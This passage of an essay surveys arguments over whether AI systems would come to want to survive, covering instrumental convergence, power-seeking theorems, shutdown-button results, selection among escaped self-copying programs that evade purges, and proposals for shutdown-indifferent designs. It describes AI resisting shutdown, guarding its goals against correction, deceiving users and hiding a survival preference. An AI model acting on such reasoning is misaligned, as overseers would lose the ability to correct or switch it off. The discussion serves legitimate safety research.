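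Boudry is right that having many breeders does not make selection blind. But their different tastes cancel out only for traits they choose. Suppose a thousand hobbyists want a thousand different personalities, but all of them tend to keep versions that are hard to uninstall. Such versions would then spread everywhere, even though nobody wanted that trait. The April paper also mentions platforms that might select AI for its ability to evade filters. Boudry attributes this only to human purposes, as in the design of addictive cigarettes. That may be true, but a model would keep the ability if it later escaped from the people who had bred it.

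The two sides agree that imperfect containment would select for resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program have escaped, and 100 of them are better at hiding. Each purge deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the better hiders, and every survivor leaves ten copies before the next purge. The total falls to about 100,000 after one round and 12,500 after two, so a defender would think the purges were working. After the third round it rises to about 13,500, of which 12,500 are better hiders.

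Boudry accepts that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate, but expects an arms race without a winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues left this point unanswered too. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Boudry and Friederich had noted that most computer viruses have no source of variation, so people have to write new ones. An arms race without a winner would also be enough for a lineage to persist.

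The July reply argues that people will have to judge complex, opaque AI systems by their behaviour, and that this limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures. The same system would fail about a hundred times in ten million tasks after release. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes some risk but points out that dog breeders worked for thousands of years without any knowledge of genetics.

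This answers the suggestion that opacity makes selection blind, but not the worry about rare failures, which could do far more damage in a system that runs a power grid than in a dog. But a rare failure is not a survival drive, and selection will make it more common only if it helps a system spread.

Müller and colleagues also argue that deception, however it arose, would give AI leverage over people, which it could use to start reproducing. Boudry replies that a language model only appears to deceive, because it is continuing a human story and its future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. The claim about spread is too strong. Hendrycks had already noted that a product can attract users merely by appearing useful. If people keep choosing models that flatter and mislead them, and developers train new models to do the same, misleading behaviour will spread under breeder selection.

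In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security holes to copy themselves without authorisation, as evidence that the danger is near. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour but say that it makes an ecosystem possible. Boudry does not discuss the experiments in his response, although he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He had earlier objected to the April paper's talk of a coming "Wuhan moment", because the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild. Müller and colleagues agreed that AI may be only at the first steps, and explained that they had meant the comparison to show the value of regulating known dangers in time.

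### What would have to change

AI already has much of the variation and heredity that selection needs. Selection would produce a survival drive only if people either lost control over which systems get copied or repeatedly chose systems that happened to be good at lasting.

A single escape would not be enough, because the escaped copies would have to keep meeting Lewontin's conditions for many generations. They would also start with the traits people had bred into them. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and would sooner lick a person than bite one. An AI bred for docility might likewise stay docile for a while, but that period could be short if its generations lasted minutes.

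Selection also adapts a lineage only to the environment where it occurs. Programs evolving without human control in today's data centres would become better at finding computing power and avoiding deletion, but not at repairing turbines or making chips, because people do that work for all of them alike. Selection could produce machines that keep themselves going only if it acted on machines that already did some of their own upkeep, so that those that did it well outlasted those that did it badly.

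## Survival as a means to other goals

Selection can favour good upkeep only after bad upkeep has destroyed some machines. A machine that can plan does not have to wait for that. If it expects to need electricity next year, it can service the turbine this year, provided it has a goal that requires it to keep running. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that almost any goal meets this condition.

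### From almost any goal to staying in operation

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, among other tendencies. He calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His opening example, which Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, is a chess-playing robot. Omohundro thinks that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for people's safety. Nobody would have programmed it to do these things. It would resist being turned off, for example, because it can't win at chess while it is off.

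In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it gets back, even if it has no instinct for survival.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its best-known form. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that more or less any level of it could go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. But agents with very different final goals would still share certain instrumental goals, which is the thesis of instrumental convergence. For survival, the argument runs as follows:

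1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. If the agent is still running in the future, it will often be able to make success more likely.
3. The agent is intelligent enough to recognise this, and it chooses actions for their effect on the goal.
4. It therefore has a reason to stay in operation, even if it places no value on its own existence.
5. The same reasoning works for a wide range of final goals and situations.
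6. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to try to stay in operation.

An agent also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to work for them in the future if it still has them. Bostrom considers this reason more fundamental than the reason to survive in the case of software, which can switch bodies or make exact copies of itself.

Bostrom qualifies the claim about survival. Agents would care about it only "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions", and a goal that ends today gives an agent no reason to exist tomorrow. Even when an agent clearly has a reason to survive, its behaviour may be hard to predict, because it could find a method that nobody else has thought of. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower must resist. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns,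 but nobody would call this a drive. If governments abolished income tax, people would stop filing returns at once, and an instrumental interest in survival could disappear just as suddenly.

### A case with four outcomes

A claim about "a wide range" of goals is hard to test without some way of counting them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) offers one. It describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function assigns each state a number for how much the agent values it, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

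Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others: studying stars, growing wheat and composing music. The reward for each outcome is an independent random draw from the same distribution. None of the four has an advantage, so each has one chance in four of being the best. The best outcome therefore lies outside shutdown with a probability of 75 per cent. If staying on leaves n outcomes, the formula is:

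P(best outcome lies outside shutdown) = n ÷ (n + 1)

The chance that the agent prefers something else to shutdown is 50 per cent with one alternative, 75 per cent with three, 90 per cent with nine and 99 per cent with 99. Shutdown is unlikely to be the agent's first choice only because it is one outcome among many. If growing wheat were just as permanent, the agent would have the same 75 per cent chance of preferring one of three alternatives to it.

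The theorems don't require identical distributions. They are about the different ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. If the rewards in the small case are 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18, which is again 75 per cent.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average over many reward functions of how well an agent could do from that state. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state scores 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places scores 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In this sense, an agent that avoids shutdown seeks power, even if it has no interest in controlling others.

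The figure of 75 per cent depends on these assumptions:

- The agent always picks the outcome with the highest reward.
- It can reach any of the three other outcomes with certainty and at no cost.
- Nothing gives shutdown a better chance of a high reward in advance, and the reward for one outcome reveals nothing about the others.
- Shutdown counts as one outcome, and the alternatives count as three.
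- The agent cares only about where it ends up, and not about how it gets there or how long it takes.

Changing any of these assumptions can change the result. Turner and colleagues note that an agent looking only one step ahead has no preference for states with more options. In the small case, such an agent would compare being off with being on and undecided, and the figure would fall to 50 per cent. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxes the first assumption by extending the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

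### The odds for an agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. He concludes that we should not think her more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival.

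This is consistent with the figure of 75 per cent because the two results concern different decisions. Suppose that if Sia stays on, the roll of a die decides whether she studies stars, grows wheat or composes music. Staying on is then worth the average of three random rewards. Under Gallow's assumptions, that average is as likely to be below the reward for shutdown as above it. The odds favour staying on only if Sia can choose what happens next.

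Gallow reaches a similar result for sequences of decisions. Sia sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With five equally promising prizes, the first has a one in five chance of being the best, so she has an 80 per cent chance of waiting. Gallow therefore accepts that Sia is biased towards options that leave her more choices later.

He finds two other biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose consequences are less uncertain. In his example with three acts, she has a 38 per cent chance of choosing the most predictable, compared with 33 and 29 per cent for the others. She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. In a small case where changing them would lead to one outcome and keeping them would let her choose between two, she has a 67 per cent chance of keeping them.

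None of these is a bias towards survival as such. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one of her possible plans takes the safe option straight away, and all the others begin with a round of roulette. All else being equal, she is therefore much more likely to play, even though an agent that played six rounds would have only about a one-in-three chance of surviving.

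In the roulette case, Sia risks her life to get more choices. But when shutdown would end all its choices, an agent that wants to keep its options open will also want to stay on. So Gallow's results don't undermine the case of a robot that someone wants to switch off halfway through a task, though they weaken the fifth step of the argument, because survival won't be the better choice in all the situations an agent might face.

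Gallow also objects to the sixth step. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Survival could likewise be useful to a machine without being worth a struggle.

Clark replies to Gallow that the case for avoiding shutdown doesn't depend on desires being random. If a goal requires an agent to keep working for some time, shutting it down too early makes success less likely, however other possible goals are distributed. He concedes that this establishes only the direction of the incentive, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do. His reply is sound for an agent that must do the work itself, but if something else would finish the job, an early shutdown might not reduce the chance of success.

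### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether the instrumental convergence thesis supports fears that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He points out that many agents could benefit from power without pursuing it, or pursue some power without trying to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

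A common informal defence of the strong thesis starts from the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. For example, an agent rewarded for opening chests with keys also learned to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen but doubts that they will grow into a willingness to sacrifice humanity. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a misaligned goal but be harmless. He also expects broadly trained systems to understand what people want better than this simple agent did. But a system could understand what people want without sharing their goals, so his reply depends on training producing both the understanding and the shared goals.

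He makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems. The first is that they concern avoiding shutdown, and showing that a machine would take control of the world requires further argument. This objection matters less for a machine's persistence, because a machine that only looked after its own power supply would already keep itself going. It matters more for whether machines would take over the leading role, but they could acquire that role without seeking it if people gradually handed decisions over to them.

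Thorstad's second objection is that the results depend on how we count outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If shutdown in the small case becomes nine dreams, each about counting a different kind of sheep, the best of the 12 outcomes is a dream with a probability of 75 per cent, so the agent will probably choose to leave the world. If defenders accept this, designers have an easy way to retire machines. If they reply that a sensible agent would value all the dreams about equally, they give up the idea that leading to more states makes a choice more attractive.

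The third objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, even if most ways of rearranging those rewards may favour staying on. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Most ways of rearranging his values over helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her would make him a criminal. But adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

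This is a serious problem for treating 75 per cent as a forecast about real machines. But Turner and colleagues do show that an agent doesn't need human instincts to avoid shutdown. How often machines will avoid it depends on the goals they get from training, which we can't learn by counting possible goals.

### One goal among many

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have many final goals. Survival can serve one of them and still conflict with the goals taken together. Suppose a research system values finishing a study at 20 points and respecting its operators' wishes at 50. If the operators ask it to shut down, staying on would gain 20 points and lose 50, so it should comply.

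In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), Omohundro considers conflicting goals, describing a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers and must decide how to weigh them. He proposes a utility function, which gives each outcome a single number for its overall desirability. The reward function in the small case can play the same role, so the formal argument can handle an agent with many goals. But random rewards leave out any tendency to respect requests, which a developer may have trained into an agent.

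Thorstad also discusses two later theorems that support the defenders. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. He proves that under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, while an agent with the opposite preference will press it. The proof doesn't show which preference an agent will have.

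One of the conditions is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. Thorstad doubts this would hold once someone had asked the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The agent might also learn from the request that its work is about to cause harm, in which case staying on may no longer serve its goals.

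The other theorem, by the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, concerns what agents learn. They assume that an agent is equally likely to acquire any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. We then can't infer from its training how much it will value states it never encountered. If shutdown is one of many such states, most of the possible reward functions assign a higher reward to some other state, as in the case of the four outcomes. Thorstad replies that learning carries over to new situations. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one.

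He is right that it is implausible to treat every reward function as equally likely. But the agent that collected keys shows that the goal an agent carries over from training may not be the one its trainers intended. The theorem is more useful as a warning about situations that differ greatly from training, such as a world in which machines had to do without people.

Designers can also counter the drive directly. Thornley, Carissa Cullen and others have trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button to change how long the game lasted. They learned to collect nearly as many coins as they could in whatever time they had, while choosing the length of the game at random. Thorstad objects that such agents miss coins they could have collected with more time. Such an agent would also make a poor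 successor, since it would be as willing to let its power supply fail as to repair it.

### Whether an agent has reason to keep its goals

Goal preservation faces a separate difficulty, which the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler call a timing problem. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Once an agent has given up a goal, this requirement no longer applies to that goal. Someone who stops wanting to run a marathon is not irrational for giving up training. If so, an agent could abandon its goals without making any instrumental mistake.

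Defenders can reply that the agent often decides before the change takes effect. Suppose a machine wants to build a bridge, and at noon someone offers it an update that will make it indifferent to bridges from one o'clock. At noon it still wants the bridge, and accepting the update would make the bridge less likely to be built, so refusing is a means to a goal it has when it decides. Gallow's result about desires works the same way, because Sia judges the change by the desires she has before it.

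This reply is less convincing when the decision and the change happen at the same moment, and it doesn't apply when goals drift without any decision. A machine might slowly come to value something else, as people do, without ever reaching a point where its old goal gave it a reason to resist. The timing problem therefore makes goal preservation less automatic than Bostrom's argument suggests, though it doesn't refute goal preservation in general.

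Bostrom himself lists reasons for an agent to change its final goals. If others can inspect its goals, it may adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that they will trust it enough to make deals. It could also want to satisfy others' preferences about its goals. An agent whose final goal is to become compassionate may have reason to change its goals too. An agent may also delete part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. He notes that people who decide to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake later, even if they don't particularly like children now.

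### What an instrumental survivor would keep

By this argument, machines would have a motive for succession that Butler's contented machines lacked. A machine that wanted to map every star would have a reason to learn how to make chips before its own wore out, though it would still have to be able to do the work.

That reason would disappear if the machine finished its task. Bostrom allows that even a modest goal could keep an agent busy for a long time. A machine that had made the 32 paperclips it wanted might keep checking that it had counted correctly. If the chance of a mistake starts at one in 100 and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the chance falls to one in ten million after five checks. The machine would carry on only if there was nothing it preferred to do and checking used up nothing it valued. Even a slight preference for saving electricity would soon lead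 it to stop.

Goals that depend on people are a more realistic problem. An assistant whose only final goal was to carry out its users' requests would have a reason to keep running while it had users. If they all disappeared, it would have no reason to maintain itself unless it expected new ones. Respect for human wishes, which Thorstad discusses, may lead a machine to accept shutdown while people are present. Without people, nobody would ask it to shut down, but it might also have lost the goal that gave it a reason to keep running.

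A machine could also let a better one replace it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the more capable one can take over. Suppose an old system expects to achieve 60 units of its goal, and a replacement would achieve 90 if it shared that goal and none if it didn't. The old system should accept being replaced only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the replacement shares its goal.

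Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) predicts that systems will make copies of themselves and spread them out, so that losing one is less of a disaster. Each copy would usually still want to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of any other copy's. Self-preservation is still only a means to that goal, so a copy that could verify another's goals would lose much of its reason to insist on its own survival.

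The goal is then what lasts. Bostrom imagines a population of software agents that swap memories, download skills and rebuild their personalities, until they resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. He suggests that it might make more sense to trace the agents' final values over time than to count individuals. A machine successor could therefore persist for a million years even though no particular machine tried to last that long.

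A machine successor might not keep much of human culture, though. Bostrom points out that an agent can prefer to have less knowledge or intelligence if the resources they use would serve its goals better elsewhere. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain. A machine that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi could start out with everything people knew and delete most of it. It would have a reason to keep human mathematics and engineering, but no reason to store human poetry once it had no readers to please.

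Goal preservation also conflicts with the open-ended cultural evolution that Dick expected of postbiologicals. Such evolution needs a steady supply of new heritable differences, because selection tends to use up the old ones. An agent with a fixed final goal has a reason to prevent its descendants' goals from changing, because a descendant with a different goal might use its resources for something else. If each new generation had a 1 per cent chance of acquiring a different goal, only about 13 per cent of lineages would still have the original one after 200 generations. An agent that foresaw this would try to copy its goal exactly, check its offspring, and reject any whose goal had changed.

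Bostrom applies the argument for goal preservation only to final goals, and expects agents to revise their intermediate goals whenever they learn something useful. A star-mapping civilisation could keep inventing new telescopes without changing its purpose. Human culture can change its purposes too, because people pass on ideas about what is worth doing, and children often reject some of their parents' ideas.

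The two kinds of change may be hard to separate in practice. A much more intelligent successor might understand an old goal differently, and its maker might be unable to check this in advance. By the two-thirds rule, a maker that was only 60 per cent sure of a better design should keep the old one. Machines that protected their goals more carefully would have to refuse more such improvements, and if their surroundings changed enough, the old design might no longer keep itself running.

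Competition could restart evolution. If groups of machines had different final goals, each group might preserve its own exactly while some spread faster than others. The mix of goals in the population would then change, even though no machine had let its own goals change. New goals could enter only through copying errors, deals between groups or deliberate exceptions, so once one group had displaced the rest, there would be very little variation left for selection to act on.

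## Survival for its own sake, and minds that would lack it

An agent has survival as a final goal if it would try to keep existing even when nothing else it valued depended on its survival. Such an agent might refuse to be replaced by a more capable agent with exactly the same goals, whereas an agent that wanted to keep running only as a means to those goals should accept.

Most people would refuse to make way for a more capable copy of themselves, and evolution can explain why. Ancestors who fought to stay alive tended to leave more children, whether or not their lives served any further purpose. A machine has no such ancestors, but it might value its own survival because its designers gave it that value, because selection among machines produced it, or because it picked the value up from human writing. Intelligence itself might also bring a wish to live.

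### Intelligence without a wish to live

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador deny that intelligence brings a survival instinct with it, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them to a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. Natural selection built a survival instinct into animals' nervous systems. AI never went through that process, so LeCun and Zador conclude that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in machines. The urge to dominate varies even among intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance.

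The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018). He notes that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle. He thinks a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Pinker's shmoos illustrate that an intelligent machine need not want to live, but the same reasoning allows for one that wants to very much. A designer could make survival a final goal, perhaps so that an expensive robot would look after itself. LeCun and Zador write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", which assumes that people can set a machine's goals reliably. The agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests shows that they can't always. Neither essay answers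 the instrumental argument that a machine would have a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct.

People who do expect machines to want survival can also blur the distinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of chatbots that "they want to survive like we do", after a test in which one learned from a fictional company email that it faced shutdown. When a reporter asked him whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it needs to survive, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). But a machine with only that reason would want to survive as a means to its other goals, not for its own sake as we do.

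### Metzinger's existence bias

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), treats the human wish to live as a flaw in reasoning. He calls it "existence bias", an evolved preference for continuing to exist, whatever the quality of that existence. He claims that when people are uncertain, they almost always treat staying alive as the default, even when this is irrational. He compares the bias to what the Buddha called *bhava-tanhā*, the craving for existence. The mechanism is still unknown, but one idea, which he takes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is that we predict our own future existence and then act to make the prediction come true.

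Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that knows all human science, reasons about ethics better than any person, and wants only to help. After studying life on Earth, it concludes that it would be better if no more conscious beings came into existence. It reasons as follows:

1. People want conscious beings to be happy, and the superintelligence respects this.
2. Conscious creatures on Earth suffer far more than they notice, because evolution has made them deceive themselves. Their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance.
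3. Suffering matters more than joy, because it carries an urgent demand for change. Most people already feel that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. Non-existence is therefore in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings, although existence bias prevents humans from accepting this.

This is a form of anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence is bad. Its supporters generally ask people to stop having children and do not call for killing anyone. Metzinger argues only that a benevolent and rational machine could conceivably reach this conclusion; he does not predict that any will.

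He admits that the second premise may be false. People might also make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain, perhaps with the superintelligence's help, though wild animals would still suffer. Quillette's *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety* (2018) calls the third premise the hardest to prove and criticizes Metzinger for making it feel obvious without supplying evidence.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor sees merit in the idea of existence bias but objects that the argument is based only on how lives feel and leaves out people's life goals. A novelist may be miserable for most of the ten years it takes to write a book and still think the years well spent. Gloor also argues that the result depends on how the designers tell the machine to do ethics. If it infers people's values from their choices, it can never conclude that their preference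 for life is a bias. It could instead work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, but there are many ways to do this, and they need not all lead to anti-natalism.

Later in the essay, Metzinger claims that a perfectly rational machine would end itself without difficulty if the arguments favoured doing so, or even if it had no reason to continue. This doesn't follow from rationality alone. If Bostrom is right that almost any final goal is compatible with intelligence, a perfectly rational agent could have its own existence as a final goal. Metzinger has to assume that the machine lacks such a goal, even though it learned from an internet full of writing by people with existence bias.

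A machine that lacked the bias would need a reason even for routine upkeep. People with no plans for tomorrow still eat dinner and lock the door at night. Metzinger's superintelligence would have a reason to maintain itself as long as there was suffering it could reduce, and reducing the suffering of wild animals might take millions of years.

### Shanahan's successor without a self

A machine might not even have a self whose survival it could want. The roboticist Murray Shanahan explores this possibility in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), whose title uses the Zen Buddhist term for awakening. He starts from the ability to distinguish how things seem from how they are, which any mind that investigates the world needs in order to discover its own mistakes. But a mind that knows it can be wrong can also wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything it perceives is an illusion. Only the doubting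 "I" then seems certain, and it comes to look separate from the world. Shanahan thinks even people who never have this thought live with the same division between self and world, and he counts the fear of extinction among its signs.

Shanahan calls a mind that has got past this division "post-reflective". It could still tell itself apart from other things for practical purposes, but would not believe in a bounded self that must either survive or perish. For such a mind, "questions of personal survival lose their significance". He finds little reliable evidence that any human has reached this condition, since human minds evolved mainly to protect the individual and its offspring.

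Machines might reach it more easily. Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about creatures that frequently split and merge. Suppose a mind splits in two on Monday, each half keeps all its memories, and on Friday one half merges with a stranger. There seems little point in asking whether the original mind survived the week. Shanahan adds stable periods between these events so the creatures can think connected thoughts, and notes that memories are easier to copy and join in software. Such minds could still do science. If they doubted everything, they would more naturally conclude "there is thought" than "I think".

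Shanahan sees no reason to expect a post-reflective mind to want to have offspring or modify itself. If every mind superior to ours were like this, the expected series of ever more intelligent machines might end with the first. He suggests that this could help explain why we see no aliens, since such minds might not care to settle other worlds. Dick's ancient machine civilisations could then exist without spreading.

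The essay is openly speculative. Shanahan allows that some powerful machines might never reach this condition, and that others might reach it only after producing more advanced successors. A mind could also lose interest in personal survival without neglecting its upkeep. He describes the post-reflective condition as in one sense a return to everyday life, with its practical problems of eating, sleeping and earning a living. A society of merging minds could likewise keep its power stations running because its projects needed electricity, even if none of the minds cared which of them would remain.

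### When death counts as zero

Whether an agent avoids its own end can also depend on where its designers place zero on its reward scale. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for a family of idealised agents that includes AIXI. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it, but researchers use it to prove what a reward-seeking agent would do.

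AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it will observe and do nothing more. If the probabilities add up to 0.98, the estimated chance of dying at that step is 2 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent will behave as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. Nobody has to program this zero, because an agent that has stopped receives no reward.

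Suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 at each. Living is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 and death is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. If its designers lower the reward at each step by 1, each step brings −0.5 and living is worth −5. The agent then seeks death, because 0 is more than −5.

Lowering every reward by the same amount normally doesn't change an agent's choices. If two ten-step lives are worth 5 and 3, subtracting 1 at each step makes them worth −5 and −7, and the agent still prefers the first. Death is the exception because its value stays at zero while the others fall, so the agent would now prefer death to either life. If the designers gave each step of death an explicit reward of zero and lowered that by 1 as well, ten steps of death would be worth −10 and the agent would again prefer to live.

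Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid any action that means certain, immediate death if its rewards are never negative and it has an alternative worth more than zero. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent will take such an action whenever one is available.

Neither agent values survival for its own sake, and the two can be equally intelligent. So neither intelligence nor even the pursuit of reward guarantees a drive to survive. In the earlier example of four outcomes, something other than shutdown was best 75 per cent of the time, but this assumed that the reward for shutdown was drawn at random in the same way as the others. If shutdown always counts as zero, it is always the best outcome when the other rewards are negative and never the best when they are positive. An agent therefore has an instrumental reason to survive only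 if it expects continuing to be better than stopping, by whatever standard it uses.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can never observe its own death. Suppose an agent starts out thinking its surroundings are equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. If it survives 20 steps, it will put the chance of the dangerous case at about 11 per cent, even if the danger is real. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the risk on the path it is following tends towards zero, though it may still expect to die if it tried something new, such as jumping off a cliff. A lone successor that reasoned like this might survive a thousand years by luck and then decide it no longer needed spare parts. Studying how other machines had failed could correct this mistake.

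The researchers warn that agents people can actually build may behave differently. They also suggest that the negative scale could be used to design an agent that would end itself once it became capable of doing so, before it grew more intelligent. They concede that such an agent would be a safety risk too.

### Bodies that can fail

Some philosophers and scientists would say that an agent like AIXI has nothing to lose, because its rewards are only numbers that somebody assigned. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that living things are concerned with their own existence because of metabolism. An organism must constantly replace its own matter or die, whereas a stone lasts without doing anything. Jonas thought that a machine guided by feedback, such as a target-seeking torpedo, serves a purpose but has none of its own.

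The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that, as well as maintaining itself, a system must be able to detect when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and change course before reaching them. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting its own wax, but does nothing when the wax runs low. A bacterium that swims towards sugar comes much closer to meeting the condition.

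In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots on similar principles. The robots would be made of soft, vulnerable materials with many sensors, and they would have to keep their internal conditions within the range they needed to keep working. Events would then be good or bad for the robot itself, and Man and Damasio thought this could give it something equivalent to feelings.

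Boudry says language models have no "locus of interest", meaning no cohesive agent whose future survival is at stake. He traces such stakes to competition between things that copy themselves, while Jonas traces them to a body's need to maintain itself.

Machines that regulate themselves would meet Jonas's and Di Paolo's conditions to different degrees. A laptop that slows down when it overheats protects its own parts, but engineers set the limit and its owner pays for the electricity and repairs. A robot that finds its own charger does slightly more to maintain itself. A machine successor would have to make its own chips and run its own power stations, and it would fail if it stopped doing so, so it would have something to lose in roughly Jonas's sense. Backups would reduce the stakes, though. A robot that saved its memories every night and could get a new body would lose at most a day of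 memories in a fire.

Having a body that could fail would not guarantee that a machine wanted to survive. Suppose a robot has a fragile body and receives a reward of −0.5 for every minute it operates. If it plans only to maximise its reward, it has a reason to let its body fail. Someone who agreed with Jonas could reply that this robot has a score but no real concern for itself. That may be true, but a machine's survival depends on what it does, and a robot without concern for itself could still service its turbine every year.

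### Machines designed for indifference

Sam Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, a preprint, argues that developers should stop trying to restrain machines that want to survive and build machines that don't care whether they exist. The proposal defines such indifference with an equation:

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

Here s and s′ are two situations that differ only in whether the system is running. U is how much the system values each situation, and G is how well each one serves the system's final goal. If the equation holds, the system values its own existence only for the effect on that goal.

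Mao's example is an AI that has spent five years preserving and expanding human knowledge. Suppose a better system is ready to take over, and the goal would reach 100 units if the old system stayed on and 120 if it shut down. A system indifferent to its own existence would prefer to shut down, by 20 units. If it also valued its own existence at 30 units, it would prefer to stay on, by 10. Mao accepts that when no better system is available, an indifferent system may resist an unjustified shutdown for the sake of its goal. The equation therefore rules out survival as a final goal but allows it as a means to another goal.

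To deal with that, Mao adds a rule that keeps the system's own existence out of its planning. The system would also earn rewards only within separate episodes, so it would gain nothing from continuing into the next one. Mao concedes that a capable system might get around the rule by planning for "task continuity" instead. Teaching the system to value its indifference to its own existence would create another problem, because it would then have a reason to protect that value from change. The proposal therefore relies on the system's design and outside monitoring to preserve the indifference.

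Mao also trained a small language model on 500 passages, most written as if by an AI that accepted its own impermanence. The model's score for talk about its own future fell from 0.73 to 0.57, and its score for attachment to goals fell from 0.95 to 0.71. Training on passages about wanting to persist barely changed the first score. As Mao acknowledges, these results show only that the model's wording changed. A model that had learned to hide a preference for survival could produce the same text.

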